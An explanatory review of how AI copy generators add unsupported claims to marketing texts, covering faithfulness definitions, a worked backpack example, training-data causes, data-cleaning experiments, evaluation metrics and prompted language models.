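# Unsupported claims in generated marketing copy and how human raters judge faithfulness to the source

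## What it means for marketing copy to match its source

Marketing copy generators use material about a product or service to write short commercial texts, such as descriptions, bulleted feature lists, advertisements and property listings. Current systems write fluently, but they often add features, benefits or offers that are not in the source material. Evaluators therefore compare the copy with the source, and the result depends on a few definitions.

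The source is the material that the generator receives. It may be a product record (a list of attributes and values such as "material: nylon"), an image, or a landing page, which is the web page a person reaches after clicking an advertisement. Many systems combine several of these. The generator in *Design Your Ad* (Xu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), built with the Chinese retailer JD.com, takes a cut-out picture of the product, a description and the seller's list of selling points, and produces both an advertising text and an image. For property listings, *Generating Faithful and Salient Text from Multimodal Data* (Hashem, Wang and colleagues, 2024) starts from structured facts about a house and its neighbourhood, together with photographs of the house.

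Mita, Murakami and colleagues (2023) give a general definition of the task in *Striking Gold in Advertising*. The task is to model p(y | a, x), the probability of each possible advertising text y given a user signal a, such as the words typed into a search engine, and a source document x that describes the product.

### From templates to prompted models

The earliest systems filled gaps in templates. *Natural Language Generation for Advertising*, a survey by Murakami, Hoshino and Zhang (2023), gives the example of a template that begins "Purchase Your Dream" and ends in a gap, where the software inserts a keyword such as "Vehicle". Advertising staff wrote the templates, so the grammar was sound, but each new phrasing took more work. Extractive systems picked sentences out of the landing page and used them as the advertisement. Neither method left much room for additions, since the wording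 came either from a copywriter, who could check it beforehand, or from the page itself.

Neural generators compose new wording. The encoder-decoder, already common in machine translation, converts the source into numbers and produces text from them one word at a time. In *Towards Knowledge-Based Personalized Product Description Generation in E-commerce*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2019) extended an encoder-decoder to use product aspects, user categories and a knowledge base, and the shopping platform Taobao deployed it. Researchers then turned to models pretrained on large bodies of general text. At first they trained these models further on advertisements, and later they just prompted large language models with an instruction and a few examples.

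Some recent systems add steps before and after drafting. *Interactor* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026), from the search company Baidu, describes a language model trained to request background from a search engine, draft an advertisement, and revise it after other models comment on it. Baidu put the system into service in late May 2026, and it covers more than 140,000 advertisers.

### Claims, faithfulness and factuality

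A claim is a single statement in the copy that someone could check against the source. Faithfulness is the degree to which the source supports the claims. Factuality is the degree to which the claims are true, whatever the source contains. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) adopts this division and points out that some researchers had used "factual" to mean agreement with the source, which leaves no separate word for truth.

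The source is easy to confuse with the reference text, a human-written description that developers use to train a generator or to score its output. The reference may include claims that the source doesn't. If the reference mentions a free gift that isn't in the product record, generated copy that mentions the same gift will closely resemble the reference but still be unfaithful to the source.

A claim is supported if it repeats or paraphrases the source, or if a reader can infer it from the source. This definition comes from *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), which deals with news summaries, and much later work adopted it. A claim that fails this test is either contradicted, meaning it conflicts with the source, or unsupported, meaning it neither follows from the source nor conflicts with it. Ji and colleagues give the example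 of a record that contains only the name of the Pickwick Hotel and its moderate price range. Putting the hotel in a high price range contradicts the record, while placing it in San Diego is unsupported because the record has no location.

An unsupported claim can be true, and in advertising it often looks harmless. Kato, Mita and colleagues (2024) give an example in *FaithCAMERA*, a dataset of Japanese search advertisements. A landing page says that a pair of glasses now gives 20% more protection against ultraviolet light. An advertisement that promises 30% more protection conflicts with the page. Kato and colleagues class another advertisement, "Protect Your Eyes from the Sun's Harmful Rays", as factual but unfaithful, because the sun's rays do harm eyes but the page does not mention the sun. A lenient rater might object that readers can infer the claim from the mention of ultraviolet protection.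 The example is close to the line between inference and addition, as is a good deal of marketing copy.

### A worked example

Here is an invented product record for a backpack, with six attributes:

- material: nylon
- colour: navy
- capacity: 22 litres
- weight: 680 grams
- laptop sleeve: up to 14 inches
- warranty: 2 years

Suppose that a generator produces the following description from it, also invented:

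> This navy nylon backpack holds 22 litres, weighs under a kilogram and comes with a 24-month warranty. Its waterproof fabric keeps the rain out, and the sleeve takes a 15-inch laptop. Effortlessly stylish, it is the perfect companion for city life.

| Claim | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The backpack is navy | Supported | Same value in the record |
| It is nylon | Supported | Same value in the record |
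| It holds 22 litres | Supported | Same value in the record |
| It weighs under a kilogram | Supported | Follows from 680 grams |
| It has a 24-month warranty | Supported | Paraphrase of 2 years |
| The fabric is waterproof and keeps rain out | Unsupported | No attribute concerns water, and not all nylon is waterproof |
| The sleeve takes a 15-inch laptop | Contradicted | The record gives a limit of 14 inches |
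| It is effortlessly stylish | Too vague to check | No attribute could confirm or refute it |
| It is the perfect companion for city life | Too vague to check | No attribute could confirm or refute it |

The last two claims are puffery, vague or exaggerated praise that buyers are unlikely to take as fact.

The waterproof claim is unsupported even if the manufacturer coated the nylon and the bag is in fact waterproof. A rater who has only the record cannot tell whether the claim is true. Copy can also be faithful but false when the record is wrong. If the record lists 22 litres but the bag holds 20, copy that says "22 litres" is faithful, while copy that gives the correct figure contradicts its source.

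Researchers disagree on what to call the waterproof claim. Under the definitions used by Maynez and colleagues and by Ji and colleagues, it is an extrinsic hallucination, and the laptop claim is an intrinsic one. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for language models from Meta, keeps both terms but defines them differently. Extrinsic hallucinations are inconsistent with the model's training data, while intrinsic ones either conflict with the input or are not supported by it. The waterproof claim could therefore count as intrinsic.

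Calling the backpack "waterproof" may not be a hallucination under the definition proposed in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025). The paper asks evaluators to first choose a reference world, meaning the body of fact that decides whether claims hold, and then mark each claim true, false or unknown. Only a false claim makes the output a hallucination. If the backpack record is the reference world, "waterproof" is unknown. An evaluator could mark it false instead by adding a rule that the record is complete, so that anything missing from it is false. The paper treats the source as complete in its example of a summarised earnings report, but that assumption fits product records badly, because they leave out ordinary features. The backpack record doesn't list shoulder straps, for example, and nobody would conclude from this that the bag has none.

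The words "unsupported" and "contradicted" avoid this tangle as long as the evaluator names the source.

### What counts as support

When a generator has several inputs, it can be unclear which ones count as the source. If a shopper searches for "waterproof backpack", the word "waterproof" is among the inputs, but it describes what the shopper wants and isn't evidence about the bag. Kato and colleagues combine the search query and the landing page text into one input, so the query could in principle support a claim. But the rules that Wei and colleagues wrote for Baidu require evidence from the advertiser's side.

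Images raise a similar problem. Hashem and colleagues call a feature hallucinated only if it appears in neither the photographs nor the structured data. A rater who had only the data would reject true statements about a polished floor or a garden. The system in *A Multimodal, Multitask System for Generating E Commerce Text Listings from Images* (2025) predicts attributes from a photograph and measures hallucination by comparing the text with those predictions. If it predicted black for a navy bag, a description of a black bag would match the predicted attributes but be wrong about the photograph.

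Evaluators must also decide how much paraphrase and inference to allow. Wei and colleagues are strict about functions, prices, offers and similar specifics. They require the landing page to contain an identical or equivalent expression, and they reject features that are merely reasonable or common. Their rules accept "3-year warranty" for a warranty period of 36 months. In one of their examples, an electric piano seller's landing page offers door-to-door delivery and the draft advertisement promises free shipping. The checking model rejects the promise because nothing on the page has that meaning. The backpack's 24-month warranty would pass. Describing its 680-gram weight as "under a kilogram" is less certain to pass, because the description follows from the weight but isn't equivalent to it. Maynez and colleagues would accept the inference, but a literal reader of the Baidu rules might not.

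The required level of accuracy can differ by attribute. For property listings, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) requires complete accuracy for some facts, such as the number of bathrooms, and allows others, such as the address, to be roughly right. It does not settle whether a vague description of an attribute is a hallucination, though it mentions that some buyers complained about such language.

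Selective copying is hard to judge under any of these standards. Mita and colleagues found an advertisement that gave a price of 6,800 yen where the source gave a range of 6,800 to 8,000 yen. They suggest that the writer wanted a more attractive price or had to fit a small space. A check that looks only for matching numbers would pass the advertisement because the figure is in the source, but a reader could easily take the lowest price for the only one.

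### Why marketing copy is a hard case

Mita and colleagues say that advertising exists to influence what people think and do about a product, and they derive two requirements from that purpose. The text must be consistent with the source, and it must select the information most likely to meet the user's needs, including unstated ones. For the search "used cars", a summary would give information about used cars, but a good advertisement would also address the buyer's unspoken worry about quality, with a line such as "All cars come with a free warranty!" That line meets both requirements only if the dealer's page mentions the warranty. Without that support, it would still appeal to the buyer, which is why evaluators score faithfulness separately from informativeness, the amount of relevant source content that a text conveys.

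Ji and colleagues observe that researchers tolerate very little hallucination in summaries and in text written from data, where the reader relies on the content. They tolerate more in open-ended conversation, where keeping the user engaged also matters. Marketing copy is often written from the same kind of data, but its writers want engagement as much as chatbot designers do.

Some advertisements are supposed to contain information from outside the source. The Baidu system must include relevant general knowledge, so someone looking for an electric piano also learns what a beginner should consider before buying one. Its rules require the description of the seller's offer to match the landing page but allow the general advice to come from a web search. A rater who judged the whole advertisement against the landing page alone would mark that advice as unsupported.

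The source is also often short. In the collection of Chinese clothing advertisements that Hashem and colleagues use, each item comes with one image and an average of 7.4 attributes. That may be enough for a catalogue entry, but it provides few facts for a seller who wants a full paragraph. The rest of the paragraph can be rephrasing, praise, or details that are plausible for that type of garment but absent from the record.

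A human copywriter can honestly add details that the source record lacks, having perhaps handled the product, talked to the manufacturer or worked on the same brand for years. Kato and colleagues note that advertising writers often use common sense and outside knowledge to strengthen the appeal. Their copy can be entirely accurate and still unfaithful to the record, because the record omits what they know. A generator has no such contact with the product, but it may have learned in training that certain features usually go together in this type of copy.

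Kato and colleagues consider two ways to make generated advertisements true. A developer could let the generator go beyond the source and verify each addition elsewhere, but this requires finding suitable evidence for every industry that advertises. The other way, which they choose as a step towards factuality, is to hold the generator to the source. This makes checking much simpler, but it rejects true statements that nobody entered in the record. The backpack's seller can avoid that problem by adding water resistance to the record as a seventh attribute.

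## How human-written examples teach a model to add claims

Developers usually train a copy generator on pairs of a product record and a human-written description. The description often includes details that aren't in the record, because copywriters draw on what they know about the product and nobody updates the record afterwards. During training, the generator receives only the record but has to reproduce the whole description, including the missing details.

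### How the training loss treats an added claim

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model to lower its cross-entropy loss. For a source x and a reference text with the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the loss is

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

where t runs from 1 to n. The formula takes the probability that the model gave to each token the copywriter used, given the source and the preceding words, and adds up the negative logarithms. A token with a probability of 1 adds nothing to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the source supports the token. In a description of the navy backpack, "navy" and "waterproof" count in the same way.

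The model can get "navy" right by copying the colour from the record. For "waterproof" it has no such help, and the best it can do is learn how often copywriters use the word. Suppose that 40% of the backpack descriptions in the training data have "waterproof" at the point where the writer describes the fabric, and that no attribute in the records predicts which ones. If the model gives the word a probability of q, its average loss at that point is

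−0.4 log q − 0.6 log(1 − q)

with all the other wordings treated as one alternative. The slope of this expression, −0.4/q + 0.6/(1 − q), is zero at q = 0.4, and the loss is lowest there.

| Probability given to "waterproof" | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.85 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 1.42 |

A model that almost never produced the word would have nearly three times the lowest possible loss, so training would push the probability up.

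How often "waterproof" appears in new copy depends on how the software picks tokens. If it draws them at random according to their probabilities, about four in ten new descriptions will contain the word. Many systems look for the most probable wording instead, so the result also depends on how probable the alternatives are. Suppose the remaining 0.6 splits into 0.25 for "durable", 0.2 for "lightweight" and 0.15 for "smooth". "Waterproof" is then the most probable word, and software that always takes the top word will put it in every description. If copywriters always used "durable" when they didn't use "waterproof", the same software would never pick "waterproof". A habit that many copywriters share can therefore become universal in generated copy, while one writer's unusual detail tends to disappear. Each token also becomes part of the context for the next, so once "waterproof" is in the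 text, a phrase such as "keeps the rain out" becomes more likely.

Training on accurate references can still produce false copy. Suppose that 40% of backpacks are waterproof, and that sellers, who know their bags, write "waterproof" only when it is true. A generator that has learned only how often the word appears, and adds it to 40% of new descriptions without regard to the bag, will be wrong in 60% of the descriptions that contain it.

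Real records usually contain some hints about which claims a description will make. If 70% of the descriptions of nylon bags contain "waterproof" but only 10% of those of canvas bags do, the loss is lowest when the model gives the word a probability of 0.7 for nylon and 0.1 for canvas. When the model then calls a nylon bag waterproof, the claim looks like an inference from the material, but it is still unsupported.

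*Generating Faithful Text From a Knowledge Graph with Noisy Reference Text* (Hashem, Wang and colleagues, 2023) explains additions in property listings in the same way. Its models generate listings from structured facts about houses in Melbourne, and they train on listings that estate agents wrote. The record for one apartment, in the suburb of Elwood, has no auction date, but the generated listing opens with "AUCTION THIS SATURDAY AT 11.00AM". For a house in Niddrie, the agent's listing gives a land area of about 665 square metres. Two models given the same record wrote 690 and 697, so at least one of them did not copy the figure from the record. Agents often mention an auction or a land area, and the models seem to have learned to fill in such details.

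### How often reference texts go beyond the source

The most careful count comes from CAMERA, a collection of Japanese search advertisements that Mita and colleagues released. The advertisements come from CyberAgent, where the researchers work. They kept only the titles, which average about 14 characters. Each title's source is the search query, the landing page's short description and the text that character-recognition software extracted from a screenshot of the page. The collection has 12,395 pairs for training and 872 for testing.

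Kato and colleagues had in-house advertising writers compare the 872 published test titles with their sources, and the writers found unsupported wording in 673 of them (77.1%). This count is strict, because a single unsupported word was enough to include a title. Only one writer made the initial judgement on each title. That writer first chose the key sentences that supported the title, then struck out whatever those sentences didn't cover, and so could have struck out facts that appeared elsewhere on the page. A cruder software check also found unsupported details in the training titles. In 6,517 of the 12,395 pairs (53%), the title contained at least one name, time, technical term or number that was not in the source.

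Mita and colleagues had already seen signs of this. They asked three raters with advertising experience whether the source implied each of 200 human-written titles and 200 titles from each of nine systems. The human titles were less faithful than the output of every system except GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Five of the systems were more faithful than the human titles even though they were trained on that kind of text, CAMERA's own training titles. The training loss may explain why. A system that favors probable wording repeats additions that many writers make, but it is unlikely to reproduce a fact that one writer knew about one client.

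Part of the mismatch arises because researchers collect so little of the landing page. In CAMERA, the share of names, numbers and similar items in the advertisements that were missing from the source fell when Mita and colleagues added the screenshot's text to the short description. A dataset that pairs advertisements with descriptions alone will therefore make copywriters look less faithful than they are.

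The only measurement for the Melbourne listings is automatic. Hashem and colleagues used FactCC, a model trained to judge whether a text is consistent with its source, on 5,000 of the agents' listings, which scored 48.48. Three existing generators that they trained on such listings scored between 48.47 and 52.71, close to the agents' score. These scores can't be converted into a share of unsupported claims. FactCC also didn't receive the photographs, so a true remark about a garden visible in them would have no support in its source data.

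The Chinese clothing descriptions come from *Long and Diverse Text Generation with Planning-based Hierarchical Variational Model* (Shao, Huang and colleagues, 2019). The researchers collected 119,000 pairs of advertising text and product record from a shopping platform, then edited the records to fit the texts. They deleted attributes that the text didn't mention and used a dictionary of known values to find and add attribute values that were in the text but missing from the record.

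This repair makes sense for training. It would add "waterproof" to the records of the 40% of backpacks whose descriptions use the word. The attribute would then predict the word, and the model could learn to leave it out when the attribute is missing. But the edited records can no longer be used to measure how far the copywriters strayed from the original ones. The dictionary is also small. The dataset has 633 attribute values and a vocabulary of about 54,900 words, so a remark about how a skirt flatters the waist can easily fall outside the dictionary. Hashem and colleagues reported in 2024 that the descriptions still contained hallucinated information after the editing, though they didn't give a percentage.

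In *DeepGen* (Golobokov, Chai and colleagues, 2022), professional judges found that the landing page supported 92.7% of the texts written by advertisers on Microsoft's search engine Bing. The rate of unsupported texts was about ten times higher in Kato and colleagues' Japanese study, but the two studies measured support differently. The Microsoft judges gave one yes-or-no verdict on a whole advertisement, while Kato and colleagues' writers went through each title looking for words to remove. The advertisements, languages and industries also differed. In both cases, though, a model trained on the human-written advertisements was learning from some texts that the source didn't support.

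### What happens when developers clean the examples

If the references are the cause, removing the added claims from them should reduce added claims in the output, even when the model stays the same. The Microsoft researchers tested this on a generator they had trained on three to five million advertisements. It wrote fluently but produced popular offers, such as "Free Shipping" and "15% Discount", that were not on the landing page.

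Golobokov and colleagues used the judges' verdicts to list phrases and patterns that were often wrong. Their rules cross-check sensitive phrases such as "Free Return", brand names and web addresses. In one pair from their paper, the landing page belongs to SurveyMonkey, but the advertisement is for Typeform, another survey service. The researchers applied the rules to the training advertisements, the finished output, or both.

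| Advertisements | Supported by the landing page |
|---|---|
| Written by advertisers | 92.7% (± 1.9) |
| Generated, no filter | 91.1% (± 2.1) |
| Generated, training data filtered | 95.6% (± 1.5) |
| Generated, output filtered | 95.6% (± 1.7) |
| Generated, both filtered | 97.0% (± 1.3) |

Filtering the training data tested whether the human-written examples caused the unsupported claims, because the judges then rated the model's advertisements unfiltered. It cut the unsupported share from 8.9% to 4.4% without lowering the judges' ratings for grammar and style. Filtering the output instead works just as well, but it discards about 15% of the generated advertisements, which Microsoft had to replace with text from other models or sentences taken from the page. The filter rules came from mistakes the judges had already noticed, so an unfamiliar addition, such as an invented fabric treatment,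 would pass through both filters.

Kato and colleagues compared two more general ways of cleaning, but they first needed test references that were themselves faithful. They could have kept only the 199 test titles without unsupported wording, but that would have left too few and might have favoured certain kinds of advertisement. Instead, writers with experience of producing advertisements repaired the other 673 in four steps:

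1. A writer chose the key sentences in the source that supported the original title. In 13 of the 872 cases there were none, and the writer used the whole source.
2. The same writer removed every part of the title that the key sentences did not support.
3. The writer composed a new title from what remained, drawing on the key sentences.
4. Three other writers checked the new title. If a majority found it unfaithful, it went back for another edit, and this continued until every title passed.

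All three checkers accepted 671 of the 673 final titles, which make up FaithCAMERA, and two checkers accepted the remaining two. The repaired titles stay closer to the page than the originals did, but the writers still paraphrased, for example by writing "half a day" for "12 hours", and 38.4% of the two-word sequences in the new titles do not occur in the source. Kato and colleagues expect the repaired titles to be informative as well as faithful, because the key sentences come from what a professional had chosen to advertise.

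The repairs cover only the test titles. For training, the researchers used the original CAMERA pairs and trained mT5-base in three ways. The baseline used all the pairs. "Data filtering" dropped every pair whose title contained an entity (a name, time, technical term or number) missing from the source, which left 5,878 of the 12,395. "Loss truncation" kept all the pairs but ignored the 40% with the highest loss in each small batch. A title full of outside knowledge should be hard to predict from the page, so its loss should be high. For comparison, the researchers also used BM25, a standard search formula, to pick out sentences from the page.

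| Method | Output entities found in the source | Output entities found in the repaired title | ROUGE-L | Outputs rated faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 68.6% | 21.1% | 29.1 | 46 of 100 |
| Data filtering | 79.0% | 23.5% | 27.6 | 59 of 100 |
| Loss truncation | 71.0% | 20.1% | 28.1 | 62 of 100 |
| Sentences picked from the page | 96.3% | 9.5% | 11.4 | 100 of 100 |

The share of entities found in the source measures faithfulness alone. The share found in the repaired title also reflects informativeness, since a professional chose what to put there. Data filtering raised both shares. But it did worse than the baseline on ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording an output shares with the whole repaired title. Kato and colleagues conclude that filtering improves faithfulness and informativeness for entities but lowers both for whole sentences, probably because it discards half the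 training data.

The claim of lower sentence-level faithfulness is doubtful because it rests entirely on ROUGE-L, which also falls when a faithful output uses different words from the reference or picks another selling point. Human raters, who compared each output with its source, judged 59 of 100 titles faithful after filtering, up from 46. Some of that rise could be chance, but the result is not evidence of a decline. A loss of informativeness is more plausible, though nobody rated it directly.

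The kinds of error that remained are better evidence about the cause. Raters found unsupported entities in 25 of the 100 baseline outputs and in 15 after data filtering. Unsupported predicates, meaning statements about what a product or service does, went from 15 to 16. Filtering had removed training examples with unsupported entities, and it mainly reduced entity errors. Loss truncation had almost the reverse effect. Predicate errors fell from 15 to 4, while entity errors went from 25 to 26. If just training on less data had made the model more conservative, both kinds of error would probably have fallen under either method. A run on a random half of the data would have settled this, but the researchers don't report one.

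After data filtering, 41 of the 100 titles were still unfaithful, and 15 still contained an unsupported entity even though the filter had targeted entities. Some of the remaining additions may come from faults in the entity-finding software, and others from what mT5 had learned in its earlier training on general text.

Developers can also keep the flawed examples and label them. For the Melbourne listings, Hashem and colleagues used another language model to estimate the probability of each agent-written listing given its record, then sorted the pairs into three roughly equal groups for low, medium and high hallucination. During training, the generator received the label along with the record. When it wrote new listings, the researchers always set the label to "low". This alone raised the FactCC score from 49.53 to 52.97. The gain is small, perhaps because even the agents' listings in the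 "low" group contain many added claims.

Contrastive learning helped much more, raising the score to 63.04 by itself and to 63.61 together with the labels. It trains the model to give an agent's listing an internal representation similar to that of a copy translated by software into German and back, and different from those of listings for other houses. The translated copies still contain the agent's additions, so this method weakens the influence of those additions but doesn't remove them.

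Examples can have a similar effect when a developer puts them in a prompt. In 2023 Hashem and colleagues asked ChatGPT, using GPT-3.5, to write Melbourne listings from records. Without examples, 26.71% of the facts in its listings were unsupported or contradicted. When the prompt included three agents' listings, this rose to 34.55%. The examples also led the model to leave out more information, as the share of record facts included in the text fell from 88.21% to 64.39%.

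This result is weaker than it looks. It covers only 50 houses, and ChatGPT itself did the counting. In the sample response printed in the paper, ChatGPT lists the Elwood apartment's intercom as unsupported, although it is in the record, and misses the invented auction. The FactCC scores don't support the count either. On a larger set of 1,000 houses, the score rose from 71.02 without examples to 73.88 with three, although the paper says it fell.

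### Tying the wording to the record

Other researchers left the training descriptions as they were and changed the generator. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2019) designed one for online shopping in *Stick to the Facts*. A version titled *Stick to Facts* is dated 2025, but the work predates prompted language models. *Stick to Facts* points out that researchers had until then paid little attention to whether product descriptions kept to the product's attributes.

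The generator has a memory that stores keywords from the product record, each labeled by entity type. When the next word should be a material, for example, the label steers the generator toward the material in this record rather than the materials that are common in the training descriptions.

The design favours the record's keywords without forbidding others, which is one reason it could still add claims. *On the Faithfulness for E-commerce Product Summarization* (2020) describes a stricter rule. Its generator has a list of words that express product attributes and can use them only by copying them from the source. If "waterproof" were on the list, it could not appear in the backpack's description, however many training descriptions contained it. The method improved faithfulness on a set of Chinese product summaries. However, a rule about single words can miss a phrase like "keeps the rain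 out", which makes the same claim in words that are unlikely to be on such a list.

Masking changes the training text. Murakami and colleagues describe a slogan generator by Jin and colleagues that learned from slogans in which software had replaced each name with a placeholder for its type, such as a person. After the generator wrote a slogan, the software put the original names back. This prevents the model from learning that a particular name is common in slogans. The method suits names, but it would leave a promise of comfort or durability in the training text.

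### Why overlap scores reward the additions

Researchers often score generated copy by how many words it shares with a reference text. BLEU measures the fraction of one- to four-word sequences in the output that also occur in the reference. The ROUGE scores work in a similar way, and ROUGE-1 counts single words. Neither BLEU nor ROUGE compares the output with the source.

Suppose that the reference for the backpack reads "A waterproof navy backpack for commuters", and that two generators produce these texts:

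- "A waterproof navy backpack"
- "A nylon navy backpack"

All four words and all three two-word sequences in the text with "waterproof" occur in the reference. The text with "nylon" matches on three words and one two-word sequence. It scores lower because "nylon" isn't in the reference, although the word comes straight from the record and the record supports everything else in the text.

A model that has learned the copywriters' additions therefore gets credit for them. Golobokov and colleagues also used such a score to choose their model. They saved several versions of their generator during training and kept the one with the highest ROUGE-1 score on a set of advertisers' texts. If two versions differed only in how often they repeated common offers, choosing by this score could favour the one that repeated them more.

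The two kinds of score conflicted in the Melbourne experiments. Hashem and colleagues started with a generator that scored 3.61 on BLEU and 49.53 on FactCC. After their changes, BLEU fell to 2.54 and FactCC rose to 63.61, so a developer who looked only at BLEU would have kept the less faithful version.

Evidence from CAMERA seems to contradict this. Mita and colleagues compared automatic scores with human ratings across their systems and found that faithfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.88 with BLEU and 0.83 with ROUGE-1, where 1 is a perfect correlation. These correlations were high even though most of the human-written titles contained unsupported wording.

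The mix of systems may explain the correlation. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had seen only three examples each, shared little wording with the human titles and were the least faithful. The models trained on CAMERA did better on both counts. A gap this large can produce a high correlation among only nine systems, even if a higher BLEU score doesn't indicate the more faithful of two models trained on the same advertisements. In Melbourne, where all the models had learned from the same listings, the less faithful model got the higher score. The unsupported claims in CAMERA's human titles may also vary so much that a model rarely matches them, in which case most of the shared wording would come from the supported parts.

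When the references are faithful, a model can no longer raise its overlap score by repeating unsupported claims from them, but faithful copy still scores lower if it uses different content than the references do. On FaithCAMERA, the sentences selected from the landing page with BM25 were all faithful but had a ROUGE-L score of only 11.4. The baseline scored 29.1, although fewer than half of its outputs were faithful.

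Using software to clean the references can also leave unsupported claims in them. For their 2024 experiments, Hashem and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to list the features in each human description, then used a version of GPT-4 that can read images to remove features that neither the photographs nor the data supported. GPT-3.5 then wrote a new advertisement from the remaining features. The cleaned text for one pleated skirt still describes it as popular with young girls, which a photograph of a skirt cannot show.

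## How prompted language models fill gaps in a short product record

Sellers who use a general-purpose language model usually paste the product record into a prompt and ask for a description. The model has not trained on their old descriptions, so it can't have picked up their copywriters' habits, and this seems to help it stay faithful to the record. *Beyond Surface Alignment* compared property listings from its AI Realtor system with listings from human agents and from a model fine-tuned on human-written descriptions. AI Realtor's listings were mostly faithful to the property data, and the other two sets contained more hallucination. The paper suggests that the model tends to copy facts from its prompt and loses this tendency after fine-tuning. The check covered supplied facts such as the price and the number of bedrooms, so it would catch a wrong room count more easily than an invented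 claim that the street is quiet.

Prompted models still add unsupported claims. In *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave six models from 2023 the records of restaurants and nightlife businesses on the review site Yelp, along with up to three customer reviews, and asked for an objective overview of each business. Annotators found unsupported or contradicted wording in 68.6% of the overviews. The rate ranged from 26% for GPT-3.5 and 28% for GPT-4 to 95% for the small open model Llama 2 13B. Newer models do better, but the annotations are still useful because they show which gaps the models filled.

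### Requests for more words than the record supports

One 24-word sentence can cover the whole backpack record: "This navy nylon backpack holds 22 litres, weighs 680 grams, fits a laptop of up to 14 inches and comes with a 2-year warranty." If the seller asks for 150 words, the model has to fill the other 126 with repetition, puffery or new claims.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, had GPT-4o write biographies of 183 people at five lengths, changing only the number of words they requested. They then used software to split each text into single facts and check them against Wikipedia and Google. In the biographies, 94.5% of the facts were correct at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For 140 other topics, such as the Hendra virus, the share fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

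Longer texts also contain more facts, which adds to the effect of this seemingly small drop. If the number of facts grows in proportion to the number of words, a 500-word biography has eight to nine times as many false statements as a 100-word one.

Zhao and colleagues then tested three possible causes:

- An early mistake might lead to later ones. The researchers put errors into the first sentence, for example by changing a birth date, but the rest of the biography was about as accurate as before (91.2% correct, against 90.8% without the change).
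- A long stretch of preceding text might make accuracy harder to maintain. New passages were equally accurate however much text came before them.
- The model might run out of facts that it knows well. Accuracy fell more when the model kept writing about one topic than when it moved between several, which supports this explanation.

GPT-4o had no source document in these experiments, so the researchers measured whether its claims were true rather than whether they were faithful to a source. The effect could be larger when a model writes from the backpack record, because the model runs out of supported facts after six attributes, but an instruction to use only the record could reduce it. To measure the effect in marketing copy, researchers would need to give a model the same record with different word limits and count the unsupported claims per hundred words.

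Other evidence about length is weaker. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that incorrect answers from the model Mistral tended to be longer than correct ones, but hard questions may produce answers that are both longer and less accurate. Niu and colleagues found more unsupported passages in longer texts, but this would be expected even if the error rate per sentence stayed the same.

The length of the source made almost no difference to the number of unsupported or contradicted passages in the Yelp overviews. Niu and colleagues sorted the records into three equal groups by length, and the overviews averaged 1.51, 1.48 and 1.49 such passages, from the shortest group to the longest. This may not hold for product records, because even the shortest sources in the comparison were several times longer than the backpack record.

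The business overviews had more errors in the first half than in the second, often in statements about the business's attributes. In answers to questions and in news summaries, errors were most common towards the end, where a model might be running out of material. This difference suggests that length was not the main problem in the overviews.

### Empty fields and familiar associations

Some of those errors came from fields left blank in the record. Several models treated a blank field as a "no", so an empty entry for outdoor seating could become a statement that the restaurant has none. Niu and colleagues counted such statements as unsupported because the Yelp records normally use "False" or "No" for a real negative. If the backpack record had a blank field for a rain cover, the generated copy could state that the bag comes without one.

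When the record omits an attribute, the model can base a claim about it only on the rest of the prompt and on associations learned in training. Pretraining on general text teaches such associations, just as training on a seller's descriptions does. If texts about hiking backpacks often mention water resistance, the word "hiking" in a prompt makes the model more likely to write "water-resistant".

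In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Enhanced Product Descriptions in eCommerce*, Walmart researchers Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) used Llama 2 to rewrite listings from the company's site. The original listing for a pair of jeggings gave the fabric as 61% cotton, 24% polyester, 14% rayon and 1% spandex. The rewrite calls this a "premium blend", adds that the jeggings "assure durability and longevity", and leaves out the washing instructions. The paper presents the rewrite as an improvement. Volunteers rated the new descriptions from 1 to 5 for general quality.

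This example can't show where the durability claim came from. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the model on Walmart descriptions, so it could have learned the phrase from those or from its earlier training. A cleaner experiment would change one word in a record, such as "hiking" to "office", and compare how often an ordinary prompted model writes "water-resistant" for each version. Neither Niu and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues tried this, so their studies give examples of the pattern but don't measure its strength.

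### Remembered facts about known products

If the prompt names a well-known product, the model may add specifications it learned from reviews or the manufacturer's site. These may be correct, out of date or about another version. Suppose the manufacturer reduced the backpack's weight from 750 to 680 grams last year and the seller left the weight out of the record. A model trained mostly on older pages could give the weight as 750 grams.

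Niu and colleagues gave a separate tag to additions that might be true, such as a statement that a restaurant takes credit cards. They still counted these additions as unsupported, partly because a model's knowledge can be outdated.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, offer a theory of which remembered facts are likely to be wrong. The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, start from the task of sorting statements into valid ones and errors. Any language model can do this sorting if it labels a statement valid whenever it gives that statement a probability above a certain threshold. They prove that

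error rate of the generated text ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| the number of plausible errors. For a backpack's weight, |V|/|E| is small, because there is one right figure and hundreds of plausible wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in its training text, and it is usually small after pretraining. A model that always declined to answer would make no errors, but it would be a poor match for ordinary text, so its δ would be large and the formula would still hold.

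Facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, are hard to tell from plausible errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the theory predicts that a newly pretrained model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The weight of an obscure backpack is a similar fact, since the brand name doesn't reveal it. A popular phone's weight is easier to learn because it appears on thousands of pages. But many of those pages may describe last year's version, so repetition does less to keep the language model from mixing up versions.

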